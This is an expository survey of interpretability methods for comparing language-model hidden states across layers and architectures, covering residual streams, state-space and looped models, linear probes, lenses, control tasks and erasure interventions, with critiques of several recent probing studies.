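# Comparing hidden representations across layers and architectures of language models to study reasoning

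## What a hidden state is and how language model architectures differ

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. The model computes these probabilities in stages, and its hidden states are the intermediate results, stored as one long list of numbers for each piece of text at each stage. Researchers record hidden states to find out what a model has computed about a problem before it writes an answer, at which stage it does so, and whether models with different designs do this in the same way. This work is part of interpretability, the study of the internals of trained networks.

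Most models in this literature are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. State-space models such as Mamba are the main alternative, and hybrids combine the two. All three share a basic scheme, which a short prompt can illustrate.

### One prompt, from text to prediction

*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tests models on short family stories. In one of them, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the text ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The correct next word is "daughter". The story doesn't state this, so the model has to combine two relations.

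A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, the vocabulary has 151,936 entries, according to the architecture table in *BidirLM* (2026). The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. In this model an embedding has 1,024 coordinates. That number is the width, $d$, and it stays the same all the way up. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something and adds the result:

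$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$$

Here $x_0$ is the embedding and $x_l$ is the hidden state after $l$ layers. The model's depth is its number of layers, which is 28 in Qwen3-0.6B. The formula describes one token position, but $f_l$ can also use the hidden states at other positions, and architectures differ mainly in how $f_l$ uses them.

Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so the hidden state at any point is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. A layer reads from it through one linear projection and writes back through another, and what it writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Halfway up a 50-layer transformer, by their count, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's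 coordinates a hundred to one, so a hidden state will usually hold many pieces of information at once. The coordinates also have no fixed meaning, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the read and write matrices to match leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Coordinate 317 in one model therefore doesn't correspond to coordinate 317 in another, which is why comparing models requires special similarity measures.

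After the last layer the model normalizes the vector, multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$ with one row per vocabulary entry, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x_L))$$

LN is the normalization and $L$ is the number of layers. To predict the next word, this formula uses only the vector at the last position, which is the final "'s" of the story. Any information from "son" and "sister" that the prediction depends on must therefore have reached that position by the last layer. A forward pass is one complete run from embeddings to probabilities.

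Widths range from hundreds of coordinates in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B have widths of 1,024 and 2,048, but both have 28 layers, so a researcher can compare layer 14 of one directly with layer 14 of the other. Usually the depths differ too, and papers match layers by relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) pairs layer 24 of Mamba-1.4B with layer 12 of the transformer Pythia-1.4B because both are halfway through their models. This convention lets graphs show different models on a common axis, but two layers at the same relative depth don't necessarily do the same job.

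### What a layer computes

In a transformer, $f_l$ has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update as the old vector plus a term from each. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "'s" can include some of the information in the vector at "sister". The feed-forward network then works on each position separately.

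Most large language models today are decoders, in which a causal mask limits each token to itself and the tokens before it. The hidden state at the first "John" in the story is therefore the same whether or not a sister is mentioned later. Encoders such as BERT have no causal mask, so every token attends to every other (*Not All Attention Is Equal*, 2026). A word near the start of a sentence has little context to draw on in a decoder but the whole sentence in an encoder. The *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) warns against interpreting a decoder's lower score on such a word as weaker sensitivity to context unless the researcher controls for the word's position.

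A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's V4-Pro (2026), for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. The experts' outputs still add up to a single vector of width $d$, so most methods for studying hidden states still work. But two neighbouring tokens may pass through different weights in the same layer, which complicates experiments that alter hidden states. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) excludes the mixture-of-experts model GPT-OSS-20B from such experiments for this reason.

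DeepSeek-V4 also departs from the scheme in a way that affects the definition of a hidden state. Its "hyper-connections" give each token four parallel vectors instead of one:

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$$

$X_l$ stacks the four vectors, $A_l$ blends them into one input for the layer, $C_l$ spreads the layer's output back over them, and $B_l$ mixes them with each other. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded all four vectors in the smaller V4-Flash, which has 43 layers and a width of 4,096. The vectors start out identical, but from the second layer on their average cosine similarity is about 0.40, where 1 means they point the same way. Layers in the first half of the network read mostly from two of the vectors, and layers in the second half read mostly from the other two. A researcher who recorded only the first vector would miss much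 of what the upper layers work with, so a study of this model has to state whether it uses one vector, an average, or all four side by side.

State-space models do without attention. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, replaced it with a recurrence that passes along the text one token at a time. For each coordinate $u_t$ of the layer's internal input at token $t$, it keeps a short list of numbers $s_t$ and produces an output $y_t$:

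$$s_t = A s_{t-1} + B u_t, \qquad y_t = C s_t$$

Mamba adjusts these coefficients for each token, so the layer can keep some information and drop the rest. In the simplest case the update becomes $s_t = (1-g_t)\,s_{t-1} + g_t u_t$, with a gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1. The memory barely changes when $g_t$ is near 0 and is mostly replaced by the current token's input $u_t$ when $g_t$ is near 1.

Such a model has two kinds of state, and papers sometimes call both of them "hidden". Each recurrent layer has a recurrent state $s_t$, which it updates at every token. The other state is the residual stream, a vector for each token that successive layers add to, as in a transformer. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz measure only the residual stream, which gives them comparable vectors from both architectures but leaves out the information in the recurrent state. That state can be much larger. In the open hybrid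 model described in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the published dimensions imply a recurrent state of about a million numbers in each Mamba layer (128 heads × 64 × 128), compared with 4,096 in the residual stream for each token. Measuring only the residual stream also leaves out a transformer's cache of keys and values, which attention uses and which grows with the text. In each of Nemotron's attention layers, the cache gains 512 numbers per token, so it becomes larger than one Mamba layer's state after 2,048 tokens.

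The recurrence in state-space models also runs from left to right, so a token's hidden state contains no information from later text, as in a decoder. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) compares multiple-choice prompts that give the passage first with prompts that give it after the answer options. When the passage came last, decoder transformers scored 14.7 points lower and the state-space model FalconMamba-7B scored 18.5 points lower. Dream, a language model that can use both earlier and later text within a block, scored almost the same in both orders.

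Hybrid models mix the two kinds of layer. Nemotron 3 Super consists mostly of Mamba layers paired with mixture-of-experts layers, which run 22 of 512 experts per token. A few attention layers in between serve as "anchors" that give access to the whole text. Raw layer counts are a poor way to compare how much processing two models do, because what counts as one layer varies. NVIDIA counts 88 layers in Nemotron 3 Super, treating a Mamba block and the expert block after it as two. DeepSeek counts an attention block and its expert block as one, so the 43 layers of V4-Flash would be 86 by NVIDIA's method. Gu and Dao use two Mamba blocks to match the parameters of one transformer layer, so Mamba-1.4B has twice as many layers as Pythia-1.4B.

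Looped models run the same layers several times, so even a single model's layer count is ambiguous. *LoopCD* (2026) distinguishes stored depth, the number of layers a model has, from realized depth, the number it runs when repeats are counted. Huginn, for example, has two opening layers, four middle layers that it runs 32 times, and two closing layers, so its stored depth is 8 and its realized depth is 132. In the Ouro models, described in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the whole stack repeats, and the output layer can produce a prediction after every loop. A hidden state from a looped model therefore needs two labels, the layer and the loop. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) found that the repeated block tends to go through the stages of an ordinary model again in each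 loop. Matching its layers to those of an ordinary model by realized depth would therefore pair the wrong layers.

### Reasoning in one pass and reasoning in text

One of the two processes called "reasoning" in this field takes place within a single forward pass. In the family story, the model must combine the relations "son" and "sister" in one pass because Curth and colleagues allow only single-token answers. This pass produces one hidden-state vector per layer for each prompt token, so a 25-token story in a 28-layer model gives 700 vectors.

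The other process is the chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Reasoning models have had extra training to do this at length. Each new token takes another forward pass, and *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes each step as collapsing into a token that the model must then read as ordinary text. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) calculates that a hidden state of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers carries 40,960 bits, about 2,700 times as many as the roughly 15 bits in a token. This comparison overstates the loss, because 40,960 bits is the hidden state's storage capacity and nobody has shown that models use all of it. In a transformer, later tokens can also attend to what earlier positions computed. However, each layer can attend only to results from the layers below it, so a result computed near the top of the stack can reach the bottom layers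 only as a written token.

A chain of thought adds a time axis to the data, which become a block of layers × tokens × width. The sequence of vectors at one layer is a trajectory. Esakkiraja and colleagues read it just before the first reasoning token, at the start, at several set percentages of the way through, and at the end. They did not have to record the vectors while the model was writing, because the causal mask ensures that one later pass over the prompt and the finished text gives the same vectors.

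Some designs fall between the two. Looped models add computation without adding text, and the Coconut method feeds the last hidden state back in as the next input instead of a token. Recently released looped models are still small, with 1 to 3.5 billion parameters according to *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026).

### Which token to read

Most measures need one vector per text, so researchers have to choose a token position or a way of averaging across positions. In decoders they usually choose the last token of the prompt, because only that token can attend to all the others. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that last-token pooling clearly outperformed other pooling methods when Google's Gemma models kept their causal mask.

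Averaging hidden states can work better over text the model has written itself than over its prompt. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions, had it write 128 tokens imagining each scene, and checked whether its hidden states grouped the captions the way a vision model groups the images. Averages over the generated tokens scored 0.410 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and averages over the prompt scored 0.184. The average over the generated tokens also scored higher than any single generated token, while averaging the prompt tokens was no better than using the best late ones. Grouping images is quite different from reasoning, but combining different parts of the generated text also helped on mathematics and science problems, with worked solutions as the reference.

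The last generated token is a riskier choice. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that repetition and drift at the end of an answer often corrupt the hidden state there, and uses the state at the end of the first sentence instead. Researchers also cannot assume that a measure fitted at one position will work at others. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), directions fitted at the last token always did worse when scored by their highest value over all tokens. The study did not test directions fitted on all tokens, which might have done better.

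Comparing architectures is also complicated because researchers usually read hidden states at different token positions in each. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) uses the hidden state of a special summary token in bidirectional models and averages the hidden states of all tokens in causal models, which have no summary token. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from the architecture or from the positions read.

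### Three questions, and the models available to answer them

Suppose a researcher has recorded the vector at the final "'s" after layer 14 for many family stories. The researcher can test what information the vectors contain, for instance by checking whether a simple classifier can predict from them that the answer is "daughter". They can also measure how the vectors are arranged, including whether they spread evenly or lie along a few directions, and whether stories with the same answer have vectors close together. To find out whether the model uses any of this, the researcher has to change the vector and observe the output.

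Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Since what a layer writes stays in the residual stream until something cancels it, a classifier may pick up information that no later layer reads. Hidden states can also be arranged differently but contain similar information. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found very different spreads in transformers and state-space models, but could read facts from both with about equal success. Many disputes in this field come from treating evidence on one question as an answer to another.

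All three require access to the hidden states, which in practice means having the model's weights. A company that sells access to a closed model returns its text but not its hidden states. The company can study them itself, and Esakkiraja and colleagues cite such work on Anthropic's Claude, but outside researchers can study only open-weight models. The best of these are not far behind the leading closed models. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro trails them by about three to six months in reasoning.

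The models whose internals researchers examine are mostly much smaller. Curth and colleagues stopped at 14 billion parameters because of compute and memory demands. Their patching experiments need a forward pass for every combination of layer, token and replaced relation, or about 1,400 for a 25-token story with two relations in a 28-layer model. Esakkiraja and colleagues ran their main experiments on models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The study of V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, shows that such work is possible on larger models, but it is an exception, and applying results from small open models to the strongest closed ones is still an extrapolation.

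## Reading reasoning information from a layer with probes

Researchers usually find out what a hidden state contains by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the input from that state. The simplest kind, a linear probe, scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the state's coordinates. If the probe predicts the property on inputs it wasn't trained on, the layer contains information correlated with that property. Identifying that information takes more work, because a probe will use anything that varies with the label.

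### A linear probe, step by step

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) built a typical probe in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They asked whether Qwen3-14B, a transformer with 40 layers and a width of 5,120, represents three kinds of reasoning differently. Deduction draws conclusions that must follow from the premises, induction generalizes from cases, and abduction looks for the best explanation of the evidence. They collected 250 questions for each kind of reasoning and labelled each question with its kind.

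They then ran every question through the frozen model and stored the hidden state of the last prompt token after each layer. A separate probe for each layer turns the hidden state $h$ into three probabilities:

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b)$$

$W$ has one row of 5,120 weights per label. Training chooses $W$ and $b$ to minimize

$$-\sum_i \log \hat{p}_{y_i}(h_i) + \frac{1}{2C}\lVert W \rVert^2$$

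The first term, the cross-entropy loss, is small when the probe gives high probability to each question's true label $y_i$. The second penalizes large weights, and a smaller $C$ makes the penalty stronger. Sahoo and colleagues set $C = 1$.

They measured accuracy at each layer by five-fold cross-validation, training the probe on 600 questions, testing it on the other 150, and rotating until every question had been tested once. Accuracy starts near chance, which is one in three, and reaches 100% at layer 32.

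Such a curve shows where a linear classifier can read the label, which may not be where the model computes it. All 750 prompts ended with the same words, so the last token had the same vector at layer 0 for every prompt, and no probe could have beaten chance there. Part of the later rise comes from attention moving information about the question to the last position.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

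Every language model already contains one trained linear classifier, its output matrix $W_U$. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this matrix to an intermediate hidden state:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(x_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x_l))$$

In the family story, this would show at which layer "daughter" becomes the most likely next word. The method needs no labels or training. It is equivalent to setting the outputs of all later layers to zero, so it assumes that those outputs average roughly zero and that layer $l$ already uses the same coordinates as the output matrix.

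*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that both assumptions fail in some models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens often returned the input token itself in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically favoured some tokens. The lens's average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, whereas those of the smallest and largest Pythia models compared differed by 0.0068 bits.

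Their tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(x_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l x_l + b_l)$$

The tuned lens's parameters $A_l$ and $b_l$ were trained to reproduce the model's own final prediction, which greatly reduced the bias. The method assumes only that a linear map plus a constant can translate between layers. Because the target is the model's output, training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that don't affect that output. The lens can still use cues that merely correlate with the coming answer, and so predict the answer before the layers that compute it have run.

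Both lenses show only next-token predictions. Qwen3-14B doesn't predict "deductive" as the next token when it processes a logic puzzle, so answering questions like the one Sahoo and colleagues asked requires a probe trained on labeled examples.

### Why width matters

A hidden state has so many coordinates that a linear probe can fit almost any labels on its training data. Suppose a researcher assigns each of $n$ hidden states a target $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

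$$w \cdot h_i + b = y_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

These are $n$ linear equations in $d+1$ unknowns. If the points are in general position (no point lies in the flat space spanned by the others), a solution exists for every choice of targets as long as $n \le d+1$. With 750 examples and $d = 5120$, the 750 equations in 5,121 unknowns have a 4,371-dimensional family of exact solutions. The researcher could replace the labels with random ones and still get 100% accuracy on the training data.

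Beyond $d+1$ points, separability is no longer guaranteed, but Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that half of all two-way labellings are still separable at $2(d+1)$ points, or 10,242 in this case. This matters when comparing models of different widths. A probe could fit random labels on 3,000 examples perfectly in a model of width 4,096 and almost never in one of width 1,024, even if neither model represented anything of interest.

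Held-out accuracy is much harder to inflate, because nothing in a new example predicts a randomly assigned label. *To See or To Please* (2026) reports this check on three models that process images and text. Probes for random labels on 1,000 hidden states scored about 0.48 on held-out data, and no layer of any model exceeded 0.53. On the same models, probes for whether the model had been given the image scored at least 0.99. So width alone can't explain the 100% accuracy that Sahoo and colleagues found on held-out questions. But width does give the probe thousands of directions in which to find a consistent difference between the groups, whether or not that difference has to do with reasoning.

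Claims about the effect of width are hard to interpret. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) found that linear probes for emotion did better on test data in models with more than about 2,000 dimensions, and concluded that abstract concepts need a large space to be linearly represented. But wider models are usually better overall, and their probes have more weights. Reducing every model's hidden states to the same number of dimensions before probing would remove the difference in probe size.

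### Restricting the probe and checking it

The weight penalty restricts a probe by favouring small weights among the many solutions that fit the training data. Solutions with small weights tend to separate the groups by a wide margin. Reducing the number of features before training also restricts the probe. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cuts 10,752 features to 128 with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. Those 128 directions accounted for 52.7% of the variance at one layer, so PCA could discard a property encoded in low-variance directions. The same study keeps all versions of a question in the same fold, so that a probe can't label a test question correctly just by memorizing the label of another version in training.

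A third restriction is on the rank of $W$, the number of independent directions the probe can use. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested it along with other methods on ELMo, an early language model, by training probes to predict each word's part of speech. They also introduced control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorize. In their control task every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. A probe can then do well on new sentences, but only by recognizing the word and recalling its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

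$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, while a small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. Limiting the linear probe to rank 10 raised its selectivity to 33.0 and lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), probably because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

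Shuffling the labels example by example is a weaker check than a control task. It shows that the score depends on the match between states and labels, but it gives the probe nothing to memorize that would help on test data. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control task. The best model for such a task is a pure memorizer, so low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe solved the real task by memorizing.

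Researchers have since adapted the idea to chains of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of thought will recover the right answer. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels have a higher AUROC than this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and chance is 0.5.

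Position alone can sometimes explain nearly all of a probe's success. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) uses probes on Llama 3 models to identify rhetorically parallel phrases in Augustine's sermons. On a ranking score with a maximum of 1, probes on the 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.91 to 0.93, while a baseline that used only the distance between phrases reached 0.984. The Llama models scored below 0.18 when asked directly, and the paper treats this gap as a sign that probing reveals knowledge that prompting does not. But the prompts listed the candidates in random order to hide their positions, so the probes had a cue that the prompted models lacked.

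### Comparing four models on 215 prompts

These problems compound when a study compares architectures. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens trained 128 layer-wise probes on four instruction-tuned models to sort 215 prompts into 16 categories. In all four models, some categories, including spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became readable at earlier layers than others. The models differed more in their late layers, where probe accuracy dropped in Mistral-7B.

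With about 13 prompts per category, getting one more prompt right raises a category's accuracy by over 7 points. The 215 prompts are also far fewer than the 4,096 coordinates of a Mistral-7B hidden state, so many directions can separate the training data, and preprocessing has a large influence on which one a probe finds. Bouwens ranked the categories by how early they became readable under different preprocessing. The default pipeline standardizes each coordinate, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.287 with the ranking from raw hidden states and 0.101 with the ranking from vectors scaled to length 1. The weight penalty is probably part of the reason. If every vector shrinks tenfold, the weights have to grow tenfold to give the same scores, which increases the penalty a hundredfold.

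The study also covered only 16 categories, so the rank correlation between two models had to be about 0.65 or higher for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting agreement. Bouwens therefore reports only whether each category emerges in early, middle or late layers. Even this coarse order may partly reflect wording, since logic puzzles and navigation prompts use different vocabularies.

### Recovering the steps of a proof

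In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) probed for something more specific than a category. Their main dataset, ProofWriter, consists of small sets of facts and rules with known proofs. In one example, Fiona is cold, and the rules are that cold people are green, green people are young, people who are green and young are smart, smart people are red, and people who are green and red are nice. The proof that Fiona is nice forms a directed acyclic graph (the DAG of the title), with arrows from premises to conclusions. "Fiona is cold" has depth 0, "Fiona is green" depth 1, and "Fiona is nice" depth 5. The arrow from "Fiona is green" to "Fiona is nice" skips the three levels in between.

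For each statement $v$, they gave the model the facts and rules followed by that one statement, without the proof, and averaged the hidden states over the statement's tokens to get a vector $z_v$. Each of their three probes has a single weight vector, which makes it rank 1:

- Depth: the score is $w \cdot z_v$, and training pushes it higher for deeper statements.
- Distance: the probe predicts the number of steps between two statements from $|z_u - z_v|$, taken coordinate by coordinate.
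- Adjacency: the probe uses the same differences to predict whether an arrow connects the two statements directly.

In Qwen3-14B, all three probes did best around layer 25 of 40. They clearly outperformed probes on the statement without the facts and rules, probes on word counts, and probes with shuffled labels. In one example, the graph that Zhong and colleagues rebuilt from layer 22 contained five of the six true arrows.

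A rank-1 probe that beats these baselines is better evidence than a 16-way classifier on 215 prompts, but it leaves two simpler explanations open. First, premises appear word for word in the prompt and conclusions do not, so the depth probe could be relying partly on whether the model represents a statement as a repeat. Second, adjacency follows largely from depth. In the test set, an arrow connects 90% of the pairs one level apart and about 10% of those further apart. A rule that joins every pair one level apart would reach an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.86 on this set if it knew the true depths. The adjacency probe may therefore add little to the depth probe.

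Larger Qwen3 models gave better reconstructions. They are also wider, so a rank-1 probe on Qwen3-14B has five times as many weights as one on Qwen3-0.6B.

Zhong and colleagues also nudged hidden states in Qwen3-4B toward values from which the probes would read the correct graph. They did this partway through 121 solutions that had originally ended in a wrong answer, and continued each one three times. Without a nudge, 47 of the 363 continuations were correct, compared with 63 after one nudge and 73 after three. Accuracy stayed about the same for solutions that had originally been right. The increase suggests that the probed directions affect the output. However, the nudges were computed from the correct proof, and Zhong and colleagues did not compare them with random nudges of the same size.

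### Telling reasoning operations apart

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, probed the text that models write while solving mathematics problems. GPT-5 divided the solutions into spans and labeled each with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula, splitting a problem into parts, or doing arithmetic. The researchers reduced the hidden states to 128 dimensions with PCA, then used a probe to find the directions that best separate the operations. They compared the probe with two classifiers, one given only the words in the span and the other given only the span's position in the solution.

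| Model | Position only | Words only | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

The scores are AUROC, averaged over the eight operations. Words alone account for much of the score, and in Qwen2.5-7B hidden states add only 0.041. To look beyond vocabulary, Jeong and colleagues compared the vectors for the same common words, such as "so", "that" and "the", in spans with different operations. In Qwen3-8B these vectors were mixed together in early layers, separated by operation in the middle and later layers, and mixed again in the last. Another test compared spans that had similar words but different operations with spans that had different words but the same operation. The probe's scores depended more on the operation than on the words for all eight operations, although the confidence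 interval excluded zero for only five.

They also ran the same pipeline on a Harry Potter novel, with labels such as "question" and "speculation". The AUROC averaged over layers was 0.551, compared with 0.936 for reasoning operations, so the method doesn't find strong structure in just any labelled text.

But the words-only classifier received only the span, while a hidden state also contains information from everything before it. When Jeong and colleagues stopped the first token of a span from attending to the 30 tokens before it, the score for the correct operation fell. A text classifier that also read the preceding steps would be a fairer comparison and might close some of the gap. The labels are also imperfect, since GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 spans. For Qwen3-8B, 14 of 608 questions appeared in both the training and test data, too few to explain the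 results.

GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text, so they describe operations a reader can identify. The study shows that hidden states track what the written step is doing, but not whether the model computes differently for each operation.

### What the 100% result shows

Sahoo and colleagues took deductive questions from LogiQA 2.0, inductive questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and abductive questions from αNLI, which asks for the better of two explanations. The datasets also differ in topic, wording and number of answer options. Because each kind of reasoning came from a single dataset, a probe trained to identify the dataset used the same labels under different names, so it necessarily scored 100% as well.

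Differences of this kind are easy to read from hidden states. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* found that hidden states in 11 models are linearly separable by scientific topic alone. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) reports that, at every layer, a linear probe can identify which of five categories of instruction precedes a question, with an average accuracy of 97.8%. When Sahoo and colleagues dropped αNLI and kept only the two datasets with four answer options, their accuracy stayed near 100%.

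Their main test was to remove the format information and probe again. They described each question by its dataset, its number of options and the length of the model's response, used ridge regression to predict the hidden states from these features, and subtracted the predictions. The probe's accuracy on what remained fell to about 33.5%, which is chance level. They concluded that format accounts for all the separation between the three kinds of reasoning, and that the model uses "a largely uniform strategy" for them.

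That conclusion doesn't follow, because the dataset and the reasoning label coincide exactly. Ordinary regression on the dataset label subtracts each dataset's average hidden state, so afterwards all three groups have the same average, zero:

$$\sum_{i:\,y_i = k} r_i = 0 \quad \text{for each label } k$$

Here $r_i$ is what remains of hidden state $i$. Now consider the probe with all its weights at zero. With equal groups, the gradient of its loss for label $k$ is

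$$\sum_i \left(\tfrac{1}{3} - \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\right) r_i = 0$$

The loss has no other minima, so zero weights are optimal and the probe performs at chance. Ridge regression shrinks the subtracted averages slightly, which makes the result approximate. The same procedure would erase information about any label that matched the dataset. If the three datasets had been in English, French and German, it would have reduced a language probe to chance, but that wouldn't show that the model doesn't represent language.

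The experiment shows that 100% accuracy in this design is not evidence for separate representations of reasoning modes, since format alone could produce it. The experiment can't rule out such representations, however. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that regressing out the dataset may remove real signal, and they suggest removing only option count and response length. Differences in topic and wording would remain, so a high score would be just as ambiguous.

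Their two other tests are also inconclusive. In one, they compared each written solution with descriptions of the three modes, and the closest description matched the intended mode in 42.5% of cases. They call this near chance, but if they included all 750 solutions, it is about five standard errors above the chance rate of 33.3%. The solutions differed in the expected direction, though perhaps only because their topics differed.

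In the other, they steered the model by adding the difference between two modes' average hidden states at layer 32 while it reworked questions it had got wrong. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same size ($p = 0.286$). The test used at most 15 questions, so the gap is roughly one question. The steering direction was also a difference between datasets, so we can learn little from its failure about a direction for reasoning mode, if there is one.

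### A design that could separate format from reasoning

To tell the two apart, a study has to vary them independently, so that each kind of reasoning appears in every format and topic. The three-way division goes back to the philosopher Charles Peirce, and it allows a construction from the same three sentences:

| Kind | Given | To infer |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All smart people are red. Fiona is smart. | Fiona is red. |
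| Induction | Fiona is smart. Fiona is red. | All smart people are red. |
| Abduction | All smart people are red. Fiona is red. | Fiona is smart. |

Real items would need several cases for an induction and competing explanations for an abduction, but their topic, vocabulary and number of options can all match. Some material already exists: *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares abduction with deduction in syllogisms, and *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) generates inductive and abductive questions from one logical framework. In the syllogism study, models generally did worse on abduction than on deduction. In the data of Sahoo and colleagues, Qwen3-14B answered 73.2% of the deductive questions correctly and over 90% of the others. The items would therefore have to match in difficulty too, or the probe might detect a question's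 difficulty instead of its reasoning type.

The researcher would then train the probe on some topics and formats and test it on others. In the table above, the kinds of reasoning also differ in which sentences come first and whether the conclusion is a general rule, so the probe should be compared with a strong baseline. *Excess Separability* (2026), which deals with labels that mark a difference between two sets of items, requires both a random-label control and the best classifier that surface features allow. If the probe beat that classifier on unfamiliar formats, this would be evidence that the model represents the kind of reasoning. Chance accuracy would show only that no linear signal at that layer and token carries over between formats.

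## Testing whether the model uses what a probe reads

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers remove or replace it partway through a forward pass and check whether the output changes. They can delete one direction, erase a whole subspace, or copy in a hidden state from another run.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the approach that much of this work follows. They erased a grammatical property from the final hidden states of the encoder BERT until no linear classifier could predict it more accurately than always guessing the most common label would. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

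A linear probe predicted whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet erasing this property barely changed BERT's word accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%, so most of the drop came from the particular directions removed. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much erasing a property lowered word accuracy, although six is a small sample.

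These results apply only to the layer where the information was erased. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers had already used the phrase boundaries. When BERT had to predict masked words, erasing the boundaries in its middle layers did lower accuracy slightly.

### Deleting one direction

The simplest intervention removes the direction a probe reads. If $w$ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, the edited hidden state is

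$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

Since $h' \cdot w = 0$, the probe now gives every input the same score. The model then continues its forward pass from $h'$.

If deleting this direction lowers accuracy a lot, and deleting random directions lowers it much less, then the later layers depend on this direction. Deleting a direction changes the hidden states more when they vary a lot along it, so a fair control uses random directions with similar variance.

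A small drop is harder to interpret. Suppose a model stores a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, in two coordinates, so that $h = (y, y)$. Deleting the direction $w = (1, 0)$ gives $h' = (0, y)$. A probe that read only the first coordinate now fails, but a new probe fitted to the edited states reads the label perfectly from the second. If the later layers read the label from the second coordinate, the output stays the same even though the model uses the label.

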